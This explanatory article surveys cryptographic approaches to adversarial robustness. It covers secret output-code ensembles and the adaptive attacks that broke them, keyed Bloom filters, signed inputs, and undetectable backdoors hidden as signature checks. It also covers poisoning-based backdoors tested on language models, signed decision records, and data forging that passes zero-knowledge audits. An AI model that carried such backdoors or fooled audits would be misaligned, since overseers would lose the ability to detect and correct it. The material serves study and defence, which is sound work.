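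An example with 100-bit codewords and a threshold of r = 0.1 shows why this might work. Two classes have codewords that differ in 50 places, the average for random strings, and the model predicts the original picture's codeword perfectly. To land within distance 9 of the second codeword, the attacker has to flip at least 41 of those 50 bits and leave the remaining bits alone. If the attack flips each of the 50 independently with probability 0.5, it succeeds about once in 356,000 attempts. It succeeds 16% of the time if that probability is 0.75, and 98% of the time if it is 0.9. The ensemble is therefore very resistant when its binary classifiers are moderately resistant, but not when they are weak.

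### How much an answer depends on one column

The attacker may also send queries, and their answers might give the table away piece by piece, as happened to the delimiters in KIDS. Shi and colleagues argue that this won't happen, using a lemma about a single column. Fix any query and any column. The probability that removing the column's classifier changes the ensemble's answer is at most

4N · √((1 − r)/(2πMr)) · (3/2^(5/3))ᴹ,

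where the last bracket is about 0.945. The proof counts strings. One vote matters only if the other M − 1 predicted bits lie exactly at the threshold distance from some codeword, and when r is below 1/3, few of the 2ᴹ⁻¹ possible strings do.

With ten classes and r = 0.1, the bound is 3.4 for M = 20, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. It falls to 0.40 for M = 50, 0.017 for M = 100 and 0.00004 for M = 200. These figures are loose because they use 0.945, the value for the worst permitted threshold. A tighter bound in the same appendix uses the actual r and is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for M = 100.

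The proof has a gap, though, because it treats the predicted bits as coin tosses unrelated to any codeword. When a query resembles the training data, the bits are related to the codeword of its class, which the classifiers learned to reproduce. If each of 100 classifiers errs independently with probability 0.1 on a picture of a cat, the first 99 make exactly nine errors about 13% of the time, and the last one then decides whether the ensemble answers "cat" or abstains. This probability is far above either bound. The proof is sound for queries that resemble none of the classes, but an attacker has no reason to limit himself to those.

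### From the ensemble to a single classifier

Because nobody can prove outright that the ensemble is hard to fool, Shi and colleagues use a *reduction*, a standard technique in cryptography. They show that anyone who could fool the ensemble could also solve a simpler problem, which they assume is hard.

In the simpler problem, the attacker faces one binary classifier trained on a random column, and he can't query it. He knows only that the true class and his target class have different bits in this column. He must find a small change to his input that flips the classifier's output with probability above 1 − δ over all the other bits.

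Suppose he has a method that fools the ensemble with probability ε after Q queries. He can then attack the single hidden classifier as follows. He trains M − 1 more random classifiers at home from the public data, and runs his method against this home-made ensemble. By the lemma, the missing classifier would almost never have altered the answers, so the change he ends up with works against the full ensemble too. Since the full ensemble falls only when most of the relevant bits flip, the same change must usually flip the hidden classifier, with a failure rate of

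δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε)/(2M))).

With r = 0.1, M = 500 and ε = 0.01, δ is 0.34. A method that fooled the ensemble only 1% of the time would therefore produce a change that flips a random binary classifier more than 66% of the time. With ten classes and 1,000 queries, the chance that the lemma fails at any point is below one in a million, if we ignore the gap in its proof.

The security assumption is that no such change exists. Formally, for every permitted change and every c > 0, the probability that a random classifier keeps its output must stay above 1/Nᶜ once the number of classes N is large enough. This condition gives no figure for ten classes, so the assumption needs experimental support.

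Keeping the table secret stops an attacker from tailoring a change to that table, but it doesn't stop a change that works for nearly every table. The assumption has to rule out such changes. With M = 100 and ten classes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, but by Dietterich and Bakiri's count there are only 2⁹ − 1 = 511 useful ways to split ten classes in two. An attacker with the training data and enough computing power could train a classifier for each split, then search for a change that flips as many of the classifiers' outputs as possible.

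### The 2019 experiments

Shi and colleagues first tested the assumption directly. They trained 30 random binary classifiers, used an ordinary ten-class network to compute altered images, and counted how often each binary classifier's output changed when the original and target classes had different bits.

The experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits used the single-step gradient attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network was 99.3% accurate on clean digits and 61.6% accurate against transferred attacks. Turning a 1 into a 7 was the most successful attack on the random binary classifiers, but it flipped their outputs only 14% of the time on average.

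On CIFAR-10's photographs, they used PGD from a large residual network, with changes of up to 8 out of 255. Most pairs of classes again supported the assumption. The exceptions were attacks that turned animals into frogs, and the researchers report that the assumption fails for cats, deer and dogs. They point out that people also confuse these classes easily. That explanation is fair but not reassuring, because an attacker who can choose the target class will choose one where the assumption fails. The failure also looks a lot like the shared, class-level noise that no code can average away.

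Shi and colleagues then attacked the whole ensemble. The attack trained a small two-layer network on the ensemble's answers over several rounds of queries, then took one gradient step on that network. The proof does not cover an attack in rounds, because it requires the attacker to fix all queries before seeing any answer. With a low threshold r, the ensemble resisted the attack well but gave honest users fewer correct answers. The resistance figures mean little without the clean accuracy, because abstentions counted as successes under attack and as failures on clean images. A model that abstained on everything would have scored 100% under attack and 0% on clean images.

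These were weak attacks even for 2019. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen published defences, warns that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A defence can therefore do well against them without being robust. A tougher test of the hidden table would build the altered images on a large set of random binary classifiers, because the attacker has to flip the outputs of such classifiers.

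### What adaptive attacks did to public codes

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) proposed output codes as a defence but did not rely on keeping them secret. They took codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their places. Four networks predicted four bits each, and the model chose the class whose codeword correlated best with the combined output. They hoped that attackers would find it harder to move many outputs at once than to move a single logit. In their tests, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 29%.

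*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also questions the defence's reported accuracy of nearly 40% when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can get more than about one in ten grey squares right. So the attack had to be failing for a reason other than the model's robustness. The paper traces the failure to the code, which squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, normalised, and took logarithms again. These steps made the gradients numerically unstable and therefore useless to the attack.

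They removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and switched to a more stable measure of progress, and accuracy at 8 steps out of 255 dropped below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each. This reduced accuracy to below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, took on the harder task of forcing a particular wrong class. Their attack takes the target class's codeword and keeps pushing whichever output bit is furthest from matching it. They gave the defence a separate network for every bit, which was supposed to make it stronger, and attacked 300 images from each dataset. The table shows how often the model returned the chosen class with each attack at its strongest setting.

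| Dataset | New attack on the coded model (%) | Carlini–Wagner on the coded model (%) | Carlini–Wagner on an ordinary model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (16-bit code) | 98.6 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, 32 classes (32-bit code) | 93.3 | 42.3 | 81.5 |
| MNIST (16-bit code) | 72.3 | 57.6 | 78 |

On traffic signs, the code halved the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the attack designed for codes succeeded more often against the coded model than Carlini–Wagner did against an ordinary one. Testing only with an unadapted attack would therefore have been misleading. The code still helped somewhat. According to the distortion figures that Zhang and colleagues report, the new attack had to change the images roughly 20% to 50% more than Carlini–Wagner did on the ordinary models.

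Verma and Swami had also hoped that low confidence would reveal altered images. Zhang and colleagues overcame this by requiring a wider margin in their attack. On CIFAR-10, the average probability assigned to the wrong class rose from 0.546 to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 assigned to the correct class on clean images. The success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%. This also matters for abstention, because an attacker who knows the codewords can aim for the middle of the target's region instead of its edge.

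Song and colleagues, in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), trained one classifier per bit of the code and made the classifiers as different from one another as they could. They reported up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack than Verma and Swami's model on CIFAR-10, but this lead is hard to interpret because that model's accuracy soon fell below 5%. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) notes that neither design actively corrects errors during classification, and explores combining such correction with a rejection option. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the code itself.

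### Attacks that don't need the codewords

Zhang's attack needs the target's codeword and the gradient of every bit, and an attacker who can't see the code table has neither. But the failure of the public codes also shows that the codewords add little robustness by themselves. Without the secrecy, the 2019 construction is another ensemble with an output code, plus an abstention rule.

Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker who uses the final labels to choose each new query. The theorem doesn't cover this attacker, because the labels make his queries depend on the table. *On Adaptive Attacks* notes that attacks using only the final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run long enough. Abstention doesn't necessarily prevent the attack either. The attacker can start with a real picture of a frog and change it step by step towards his picture of a cat, keeping only the steps after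 which the model still labels it "frog".

Theft of the weights is a bigger problem here than with scrambled inputs. Someone who steals a pixel-shuffling model without its key still has to search for the key, but someone who steals the M binary classifiers can recover the table by running a few labelled pictures of each class through them and recording each classifier's most common answer for each class. The owner can respond by drawing a new table and retraining all M classifiers.

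### Renaming or encrypting the label

Training one ordinary model and replacing its answers with secret codes, so that the server sends "K7" for "grant" and "Q2" for "deny", would take much less computation but would not protect against evasion. Any change to an application that makes the plain model misclassify it also works on the renamed model, because the two have the same decision boundary. By contrast, two lenders with different hidden tables train different classifiers, which will give different decisions on some applications near the boundary.

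Disguising the labels can slow down an attacker who needs to read the answers, but if each class always has the same code name, he can still see when a change to his input changes the answer. Encryption hides these changes from an eavesdropper, but Ben still learns the decision when the money arrives.

The hidden table does not protect the message that carries the label, so the lender would still need a MAC or a signature on that message.

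## Signed inputs and the theory of unforgeable decisions

Scrambled inputs and hidden class codes depend on how trained classifiers behave, so their designers could offer experiments and assumptions but no complete proof of security. Such a proof exists for the simpler decision of whether an item is on a list.

### Checking a list through a keyed permutation

A mail server may keep a list of approved senders and mark everyone else's mail as spam. To save memory, it can store the list in a *Bloom filter*, a compressed record of a set. The filter always returns "yes" for an item in the set, but because of the compression, it also returns "yes" for any other item with some small probability ε. A wrong "yes" is a *false positive*, and a spammer who finds one gets his mail through. With ε = 1%, a filter for 10,000 addresses needs at least 66,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, while the addresses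 themselves might take 250 kilobytes.

The usual analysis assumes that the person choosing the addresses knows nothing about the filter's random choices. But a spammer can open an account, write to himself, see whether the filter marks the message, and choose his next address accordingly. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, define security against him with a game:

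1. The attacker chooses the set, so he knows everything on the list.
2. The owner builds the filter, using random bits that the attacker doesn't see.
3. The attacker queries any items he likes, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers.
4. He names an item that is outside the set and that he has not queried. He wins if the filter answers "yes" to it.

The defence is a *pseudorandom permutation*, a keyed function that shuffles all possible items so that nobody without the key can tell the result from a random shuffle. Standard block ciphers such as AES are designed to be pseudorandom permutations. The owner draws a key K, replaces every item x on the list with its permuted value F_K(x), and builds an ordinary Bloom filter from the results. The owner also applies F_K to every later query.

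Suppose first that the shuffle is truly random. The attacker has never queried his final item, so his earlier queries told him nothing about its scrambled form, which is a random value. We can treat that value as if we had picked it before building the filter, so the usual analysis applies and he wins with probability at most ε. If some attacker won noticeably more often than ε when the shuffle is F_K, we could break the cipher by running him against a box containing either F_K or a random shuffle and using his success rate to tell which one it held. So an efficient attacker, meaning one whose computing time grows only polynomially with the key length, wins with probability at most ε plus a negligible amount.

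The protection requires one encryption per query and memory for the key, perhaps 128 bits on top of the 66,000. Naor and Yogev built a version that uses the AES instructions in modern processors and report that it is essentially as fast as an unprotected filter. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) restates the proof and measures lookups with protected filters in the database engines LevelDB and RocksDB.

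The permutation doesn't remove the false positives. A spammer who opens 100 accounts can still expect one of them to pass, but that success doesn't help him guess which address will pass next. He wants many working addresses from a few queries, because each account costs him something and the owner can block an address once he abuses it. With the permutation, he still has to open about 100 accounts for each working address.

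Naor and Yogev also proved that some cryptography is unavoidable. If *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, did not exist, an efficient attacker could defeat any Bloom filter that saves a useful amount of memory. In a kind of model extraction, the attacker would query random items, then work backwards to a set and a string of random bits that would have produced the same answers. After enough queries, a filter built from that set and those bits would agree with the real one almost everywhere, so the attacker could search it for false positives without querying the real one further.

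### Equality and similarity

A permutation preserves whether two items are equal. List membership depends only on this, so x is on the list exactly when F_K(x) is on the scrambled list. The owner can therefore destroy every other relation between items without making the filter less accurate.

The lender's model also needs similar applications to stay similar, which a cipher prevents. The keyed image transformations keep similar pictures similar, so they are not pseudorandom, and Naor and Yogev's proof does not cover them.

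The mistakes also have different causes. False positives in a Bloom filter are a by-product of compression, so a random shuffle can make their locations unpredictable. A classifier's mistakes tend to lie close to its decision boundary, and an attacker can find them by moving an input towards it.

### Accepting only signed inputs

A classifier can still use cryptography if it leaves the input readable and attaches a digital signature. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, begin with a simple version of this idea. For the lender it would work as follows:

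1. Ben's bank signs his figures x with its secret key, and Ben submits x with the signature σ.
2. The lender checks σ with the bank's public key.
3. If the check fails, the lender reports tampering and gives no label.
4. If it passes, the model labels x as usual.

Ben gains nothing by altering only the signature σ, because his figures x stay the same. If he alters x, he must forge the bank's signature on the new figures. Garg and colleagues prove that if the model errs on a fraction α of genuine applications, an efficient attacker can raise the error rate above α by no more than a negligible amount.

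Signing the inputs leaves the model's weak spots in place, so an attacker with unlimited computing time could try possible signatures until one passed and then exploit them. If the model errs on 2% of genuine inputs but small changes could fool it on 90%, the signed version's error rate stays at about 2% against an efficient attacker but rises to 90% against one with unlimited time.

In the standard definition of a learning problem, the learner receives only examples, which leaves no place for the bank's public key. Garg and colleagues therefore changed this design to generate a new pair of keys for every example and put the public key inside the input. An attacker could then substitute his own public key and sign whatever he likes. To prevent this, they encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that changing it to a different key requires altering a large share of its bits,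 more than the attacker is allowed to change.

The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change. This assumption fits an attacker who makes faint changes to a picture, but Ben fills in the whole form. The lender should use the simple version with the bank's fixed key, because Ben would then have to forge a signature even if he rewrote everything. He could still replay an application that the bank signed for Ana, so the signature should also cover the applicant's name and the application number.

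Reporting tampering isn't always an option, because a system such as a car reading a traffic sign has to act on some answer. For such cases, Garg and colleagues built an artificial task with two labels, 0 and 1. Each example carries many copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy passes the check. An attacker must therefore forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, or spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited computation can push the error rate to one half. But whoever prepares the examples must already know every label to decide which ones get a valid signature, and a lender with that knowledge wouldn't need the model.

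Garg and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction, from robustness to hardness. Finding a small change that fools a known classifier is a puzzle whose solution is easy to check. If solutions often exist but efficient attackers noticeably often fail to find them, then some puzzles with easily checked solutions must be hard on average. Garg and colleagues leave open whether one-way functions follow, as they do for Bloom filters. They also cite an earlier result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody about inputs whose features vary independently. For these inputs, an attacker limited in how many features he can change can find successful changes efficiently, so computational hardness does not help the defender.

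### Why nobody can sign the right label

The assumption that every genuine input arrives with a signature fails for ordinary photographs and text. Light from a stop sign reaches a car's camera unsigned, and most writing has no signature that a classifier could check. A classifier that rejected unsigned inputs would reject nearly everything, but if it accepted them, an attacker could strip the signature from an input and alter the rest. Garg and colleagues list natural tasks such as image classification as an open problem.

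A manufacturer could build cameras that sign each picture as they take it. The signature would reveal any later change to the pixels, but not stickers on the stop sign, because the camera would sign a faithful picture of the stickers. Ben's trick with his brother works the same way. If he edits his debt from 30,000 to 19,000 dollars after the bank has signed, the signature check fails. If he first moves 11,000 dollars of the debt into his brother's name, the bank truthfully signs 19,000 and the model grants the loan. A valid signature shows who prepared an input and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the correct label is.

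An attacker who can get many inputs signed can also look for the model's ordinary mistakes. In Garg and colleagues' game, the attacker receives one random example and must work from that, but an attacker with a signing camera could photograph the same object repeatedly from different angles. If the model errs independently on 2% of the pictures, he needs about 50 on average to find a genuine, signed picture that it gets wrong.

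### A signature check hidden in the model

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how an attacker could use signatures. Their attacker is whoever trains the model, such as a contractor the lender has hired. He adds a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer on inputs he has prepared.

The contractor creates a pair of keys and builds a check for his own signatures into the network. The check reads an inconspicuous part of each input, such as the lowest bit of every colour value in a scanned document. If those bits contain a valid signature, the network returns the label the contractor wants. Otherwise it returns the same label as the honest model. The contractor can therefore choose the decision for almost any input by changing it imperceptibly. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has enough room,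 since it has 3,072 colour values and a common type of signature takes 512 bits.

The proof for this construction establishes *black-box undetectability*, meaning that an efficient examiner who can only send inputs and read answers cannot tell the altered model from the honest one. The two differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging a signature. The lender could test the model on millions of applications and find nothing. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, point out that the guarantee holds only for black-box access. An examiner who reads the weights may recognise the signature check and remove it, but he could not use the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key.

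Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also proved, for a narrower class of models, *white-box undetectability*, which holds even against an examiner who reads all the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes the two results by how the backdoor gets into the model. The white-box result applies to models built on random features, where the trainer draws part of the network at random and fits only the rest to the data. The contractor follows the training procedure but rigs the random draws. The proof doesn't extend to a network whose layers all learn from data.

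### Correcting an answer without detecting the attack

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to cancel its effect. Gluch and Goldwasser describe a 2024 result by Goldwasser and other colleagues that does this when the correct answer is a linear function, or a polynomial of low degree, of the input. The lender's score is linear, so for any r and r′

s(x) = s(x + r) − s(r + r′) + s(r′).

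Ben's application is x = (5, 3). With r = (2, 1) and r′ = (1, 4), the lender asks the model to score (7, 4), (3, 5) and (1, 4). The model returns −2, −13 and −14, and the lender computes −2 + 13 − 14 = −3, which is Ben's correct score. If the lender draws r and r′ at random from a wide enough range, the three inputs look random and don't preserve a signature hidden in Ben's figures. The method needs a model that is right on most random inputs and returns scores rather than labels, which can't be added and subtracted.

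Gluch and Goldwasser asked whether an owner can ever answer bad inputs correctly when detecting them is impossible. In their game, the trainer publishes a model, and the attacker studies it and sends any inputs, including ones that look nothing like natural data. A defender that uses *detection* must flag the inputs the model gets wrong. One that uses *mitigation* must either flag an input or return a correct answer, which may differ from the published model's.

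For classification, anyone who can mitigate errors can also detect them, and vice versa. A defender who can mitigate computes his own label privately and compares it with the published model's. Only one label can be correct, so if they differ, he knows there is an error and flags it. When a model writes text, however, two good answers to the same question may differ, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

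In the latest version of the paper, with Struss as a co-author and the new title *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the comparison is about when the defender does the work. A *published defence* fixes its model and its rule for flagging inputs before the attacker moves, though it may keep its random choices private. An *active defence* also computes after the input arrives. For classification, the defender can turn any active defence into a published one at about the combined cost of its training and its later computation. For generation, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where an active defence succeeds and every published defence within the same training budget fails:

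1. Each question contains a stage ℓ of a long calculation that nobody can greatly speed up by working in parallel, along with a proof that someone really reached that stage. A valid answer must be at least √ℓ steps further on, and it can serve as the next question.
2. Half of the questions arrive encrypted, in a form that lets the model compute on them without decrypting them. The defender can't see how advanced an encrypted question is.
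3. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as questions until it fails. If training covered a million steps, he needs about 2,000 rounds, because each round gains √ℓ steps.
4. He encrypts the question on which the model failed and submits it. It looks like any other encrypted question, so the published defence can neither answer it nor single it out.
5. An active defender starts from the stage in the question and calculates about 1,000 further steps, which gives a valid answer.

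A companion task replaces the steps with signatures that the parties can get only from training examples. In this task, the active defender needs fresh examples when the question arrives, and their number is roughly the square root of the number used in training.

These tasks were designed to prove that a gap is possible, and they don't measure how well any real text generator resists attack. Gluch and Goldwasser connect them to reports that language models often resist attacks better when they spend more computation on an answer. But the theorem doesn't explain those reports, because its defender runs a separate calculation instead of letting the published model reason for longer.

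In some classification tasks, a defender can neither detect an attacker's inputs nor label them correctly. Gluch and Goldwasser show how to turn any task with two labels into such a task. They attach an encrypted 0 to every natural input and flip the correct label only if the encrypted bit is a 1. Natural inputs therefore keep their labels, and a model can still learn them. An attacker can instead attach an encrypted random bit using only the public key. No efficient defender without the secret key can tell this input from a natural one or guess its correct label much better than by tossing a coin. This is a *transferable attack*, which works against every defender of limited computing power. Gluch and Goldwasser also prove that every learnable classification task has either such an attack or a published defence once the stronger side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources.

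### Keys planted through training data

The contractor in the 2022 attack builds the network himself. An attacker with less access might try *poisoning*, adding examples with labels he chooses to the training data. He would want to plant a keyed rule that only he can use, even if the owner later reads every weight.

Kaneko proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning training data can't prevent the model's owner from learning to recognise its triggers, the inputs that activate it. The proof assumes that the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of the poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work on new triggers, the model must have learned the rule from those examples. An owner with equally many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard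 to learn this way, the attacker's training also fails.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker when the model is *self-contained*, which Kaneko uses to mean that it needs no outside service to decide whether an input is a trigger. The key must either enter with the input, including any standing instructions, or influence the weights. An owner who can read everything will see a key in the input. If the key influenced the weights, it did so through the labels, so the owner can learn the rule by repeating the training. Kaneko calls this *key localization*.

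Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The secret key assigned a weight to each position, and the list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version the key picked out a single position, and in the hard version all 16 weights were random. The table shows the range of scores across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

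| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples (%) | Attacker's model, new examples (%) | Owner's reconstruction, new examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94 | 86–94 | 85–93 |
| Sixteen random weights | 82–87 | 50–51 | 48–51 |

Both keys were secret, but the attacker never got a working backdoor that the owner couldn't reconstruct. With the hard rule, his model memorised much of its training data and learned nothing that applied to new inputs.

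Assuming that the owner has labelled triggers is demanding, because an attacker has reason to keep triggers rare. In another experiment, where a trigger had to contain up to ten particular strings, Kaneko used an existing tool to search the altered model for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's responses. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

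The result also doesn't cover every key inside a self-contained model. An attacker who writes a rule directly into the weights, rigs the random choices in training, or designs the training inputs around his key can give the model information that the labels don't carry. The theorem therefore doesn't cover either of the 2022 backdoors.

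## Authenticating the decision itself

After the model denies Ben's loan, the lender has to get that decision to the branch office unaltered. MACs and signatures suit this because the branch only needs to check that the record matches, bit for bit, the one the lender wrote. But they protect only what the lender puts in the record, and a record like "application 4112: deny" omits a lot.

### The fields of a decision record

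A fuller record has six fields, and a single tag or signature covers them all. The second field uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint of data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

| Field | Ben's record | What a cheat could do if the tag didn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 7, plus a hash of its weights | Pass off a test model's answer as the live model's |
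| Hash of the input | Hash of "application 4112, income 5, debt 3" and a random string | Attach Ana's "grant" to Ben's application |
| Output | deny | Change "deny" to "grant" |
| Recipient | Branch 12 | Take one "grant" to two branches and collect twice |
| Time | 7 October, 10:15 | Use a record from March in October |
| Request value | A random number that the branch sent with its request | Present an old answer as the reply to a new request |

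The hash keeps Ben's finances out of the record only if its input includes the random string. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed answers from language-model services, warns that an observer can guess a short request by hashing every possibility. If incomes and debts are whole thousands of dollars from 0 to 200,000, there are only 201 × 201 = 40,401 pairs to try.

A lender that sets the time from its own clock can backdate a record. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore adds a timestamp from an outside authority. It also includes the standing instructions and scoring rules in the hashed input, because a language model's answer depends on them as well as on the application.

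A timestamp alone doesn't stop replay. If the branch accepts records up to an hour old, a copied record works until it is an hour old. With a request value, the branch accepts only a record containing the number it just sent, and it accepts each number only once.

### Computing and checking the tag

The lender must first write the fields in a fixed order with clear boundaries. If it ran them together, "model 1, branch 12" and "model 11, branch 2" would both become "112" and get the same tag.

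A scaled-down version of a real type of MAC shows the calculation. Each field becomes a number below 101: model 7, input hash 58, output 0 (1 would mean "grant"), branch 12, time 34, request value 90. The secret key is the pair a = 5 and b = 40.

1. Start from zero. For each field in turn, add the field, multiply by a, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The running totals are 35, 61, 2, 70, 15 and 20.
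2. Add b. The tag is 60.
3. The branch, which also knows a and b, repeats the calculation on the record it receives and compares the tags.

If Ben changes the output to 1, the branch computes a tag of 79 and rejects the record because its tag is 60. To correct the tag, Ben would have to add a⁴, which is 19 modulo 101, but he doesn't know a. Whatever he changes, his new tag can be right for at most 6 of the 101 possible values of a. With a prime near 2¹²⁸ in place of 101, his chance of success is about 6 in 2¹²⁸. The lender needs a new b for every record because reusing one can reveal a.

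Many systems instead use HMAC, which hashes the whole message together with a key and can safely tag many messages under the same key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a language model asks a separate program to run tools such as an e-mail search. For each call, the program tags a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The language model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened.

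### Who can check, and who can forge

A shared key is less secure when many people need to check records. If fifty branches hold the same MAC key, a dishonest clerk at any of them can forge records that the others will accept. The lender can give each branch its own key, but a branch can still forge records addressed to itself.

If the lender signs the record, the branches, Ben and a court can all check it, but only the lender can produce the signature. *Notarized Agents* (2026) uses signatures to record what AI agents do on their owners' behalf. The service that carries out an agent's request writes a receipt containing hashes of the input and output, encrypts it for the owner, and signs the encrypted receipt. The agent can't alter the record of its actions because it doesn't hold the signing key.

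Signatures take more computation than MACs, but the difference hardly matters for a loan. Ben may care more that anyone who obtains his signed denial can prove to anyone else that it is genuine. With a MAC, they could convince only people who hold the key and trust one another not to forge.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which sorts methods for governing deployed AI systems by feasibility, found no vendor offering a certificate for each output that ties that output to the input, the model weights and the hardware setup.

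### Valid records of bad decisions

If Ben gets his loan by moving debt into his brother's name, the lender signs a valid record of that decision. The branch has no reason to reject the record, but it may help later because the hash commits the lender to the figures it received.

The lender can also lie. Suppose a manager wants fewer loans in Ana's neighbourhood and signs "deny" on her application, although the model gave her a score of 2. Her record still passes every check. Including a hash of the weights in the record doesn't help, because the lender can write down the hash of model 7 while running model 6, or no model at all. *AEX* explicitly does not treat its signatures as evidence of which model ran.

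The lender could have sealed hardware sign the decision, so that Ana has to trust the hardware instead of the manager. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a protected area of the processor that signs a statement binding the output to the model, the inputs, the standing instructions and a request value from whoever is checking.

Alternatively, a checker can verify the decision by repeating the calculation. *EigenAI* (2026) runs language models so that the same request on the same type of hardware always produces the same bytes. The operator signs hashes of the request and the output, so a checker who reruns the request can expose a false receipt. But the checker needs the model, and the lender won't give Ana its weights.

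### Proving that the model gave the answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender could use one as follows:

1. It publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a string that hides them but that the lender can't later open to different weights.
2. Ana sends (6, 2).
3. The lender returns a label, with a proof that it knows weights which match the commitment and give that label on (6, 2).
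4. Ana checks the proof against the commitment.

The manager can no longer pass off a denial as the model's decision, because the committed weights give Ana a score above zero and no efficient algorithm can prove otherwise. Ana learns nothing about the weights beyond what the label reveals, but she can still use labels from repeated queries to extract the model.

Such a proof takes very little computation for two features, but language models have billions of weights, and the published estimates for them are hard to compare. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. It also repeats an extrapolation that proving 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 18 days, which is 803 seconds multiplied by 2,000. But *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token on a model of the same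 size, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The two figures agree only if the 803-second proof covered some 2,000 tokens. A provider that proved a text of that length in one pass, after completing it, would need about 13 minutes.

*Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter on a 32-billion-parameter model, or 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. Part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor, and *Sable*'s proofs don't yet hide the weights. FlashProve hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per parameter that the model uses for a token. On ordinary processors, proofs remain slow even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for a context of only 16 tokens took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

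Checking a proof takes much less work than making one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, and 2.36 seconds to check it. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and includes some of the model's weights. Because the method checks only that path, it can also miss a fault elsewhere in the network.

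Even a full proof of inference shows only that the committed model gave the answer. *Confidential Guardian*, by Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, considers a lender that refers applicants elsewhere when its model is unsure. The proof stops the lender from making up a low confidence score, but the lender can still train the model to output low scores for certain groups of applicants. Their system therefore also tests whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a reference dataset.

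### Passing an audit with forged training data

An auditor can ask the lender to prove in zero knowledge that its committed model is accurate on a set of test cases. *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* (2025) describes an attack that defeats such audits without breaking any of the cryptography. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) give the full version in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, using the example of an insurer that profits from denying claims.

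The attack works if the provider sees the test cases before committing to a model. Suppose our lender wants to deny nearly everyone, and the auditor's test cases include Ana's application (6, 2), correctly labelled "grant". The lender adds that case to its training data, along with four near-copies, (6.01, 2), (5.99, 2), (6, 2.01) and (6, 1.99), all labelled "deny". It does the same for every other test case. It then trains a decision tree on this data. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of threshold questions, and the lender keeps adding questions until each group of training examples has a single label.

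Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree grants a loan only to applicants within the chosen distance of a test case, here 100 dollars in each figure. The tree gets every test case right and denies almost everyone else. The lender can still prove that it trained the tree correctly on its data, that the tree is accurate on the auditor's cases, and that it uses the same tree for customers.

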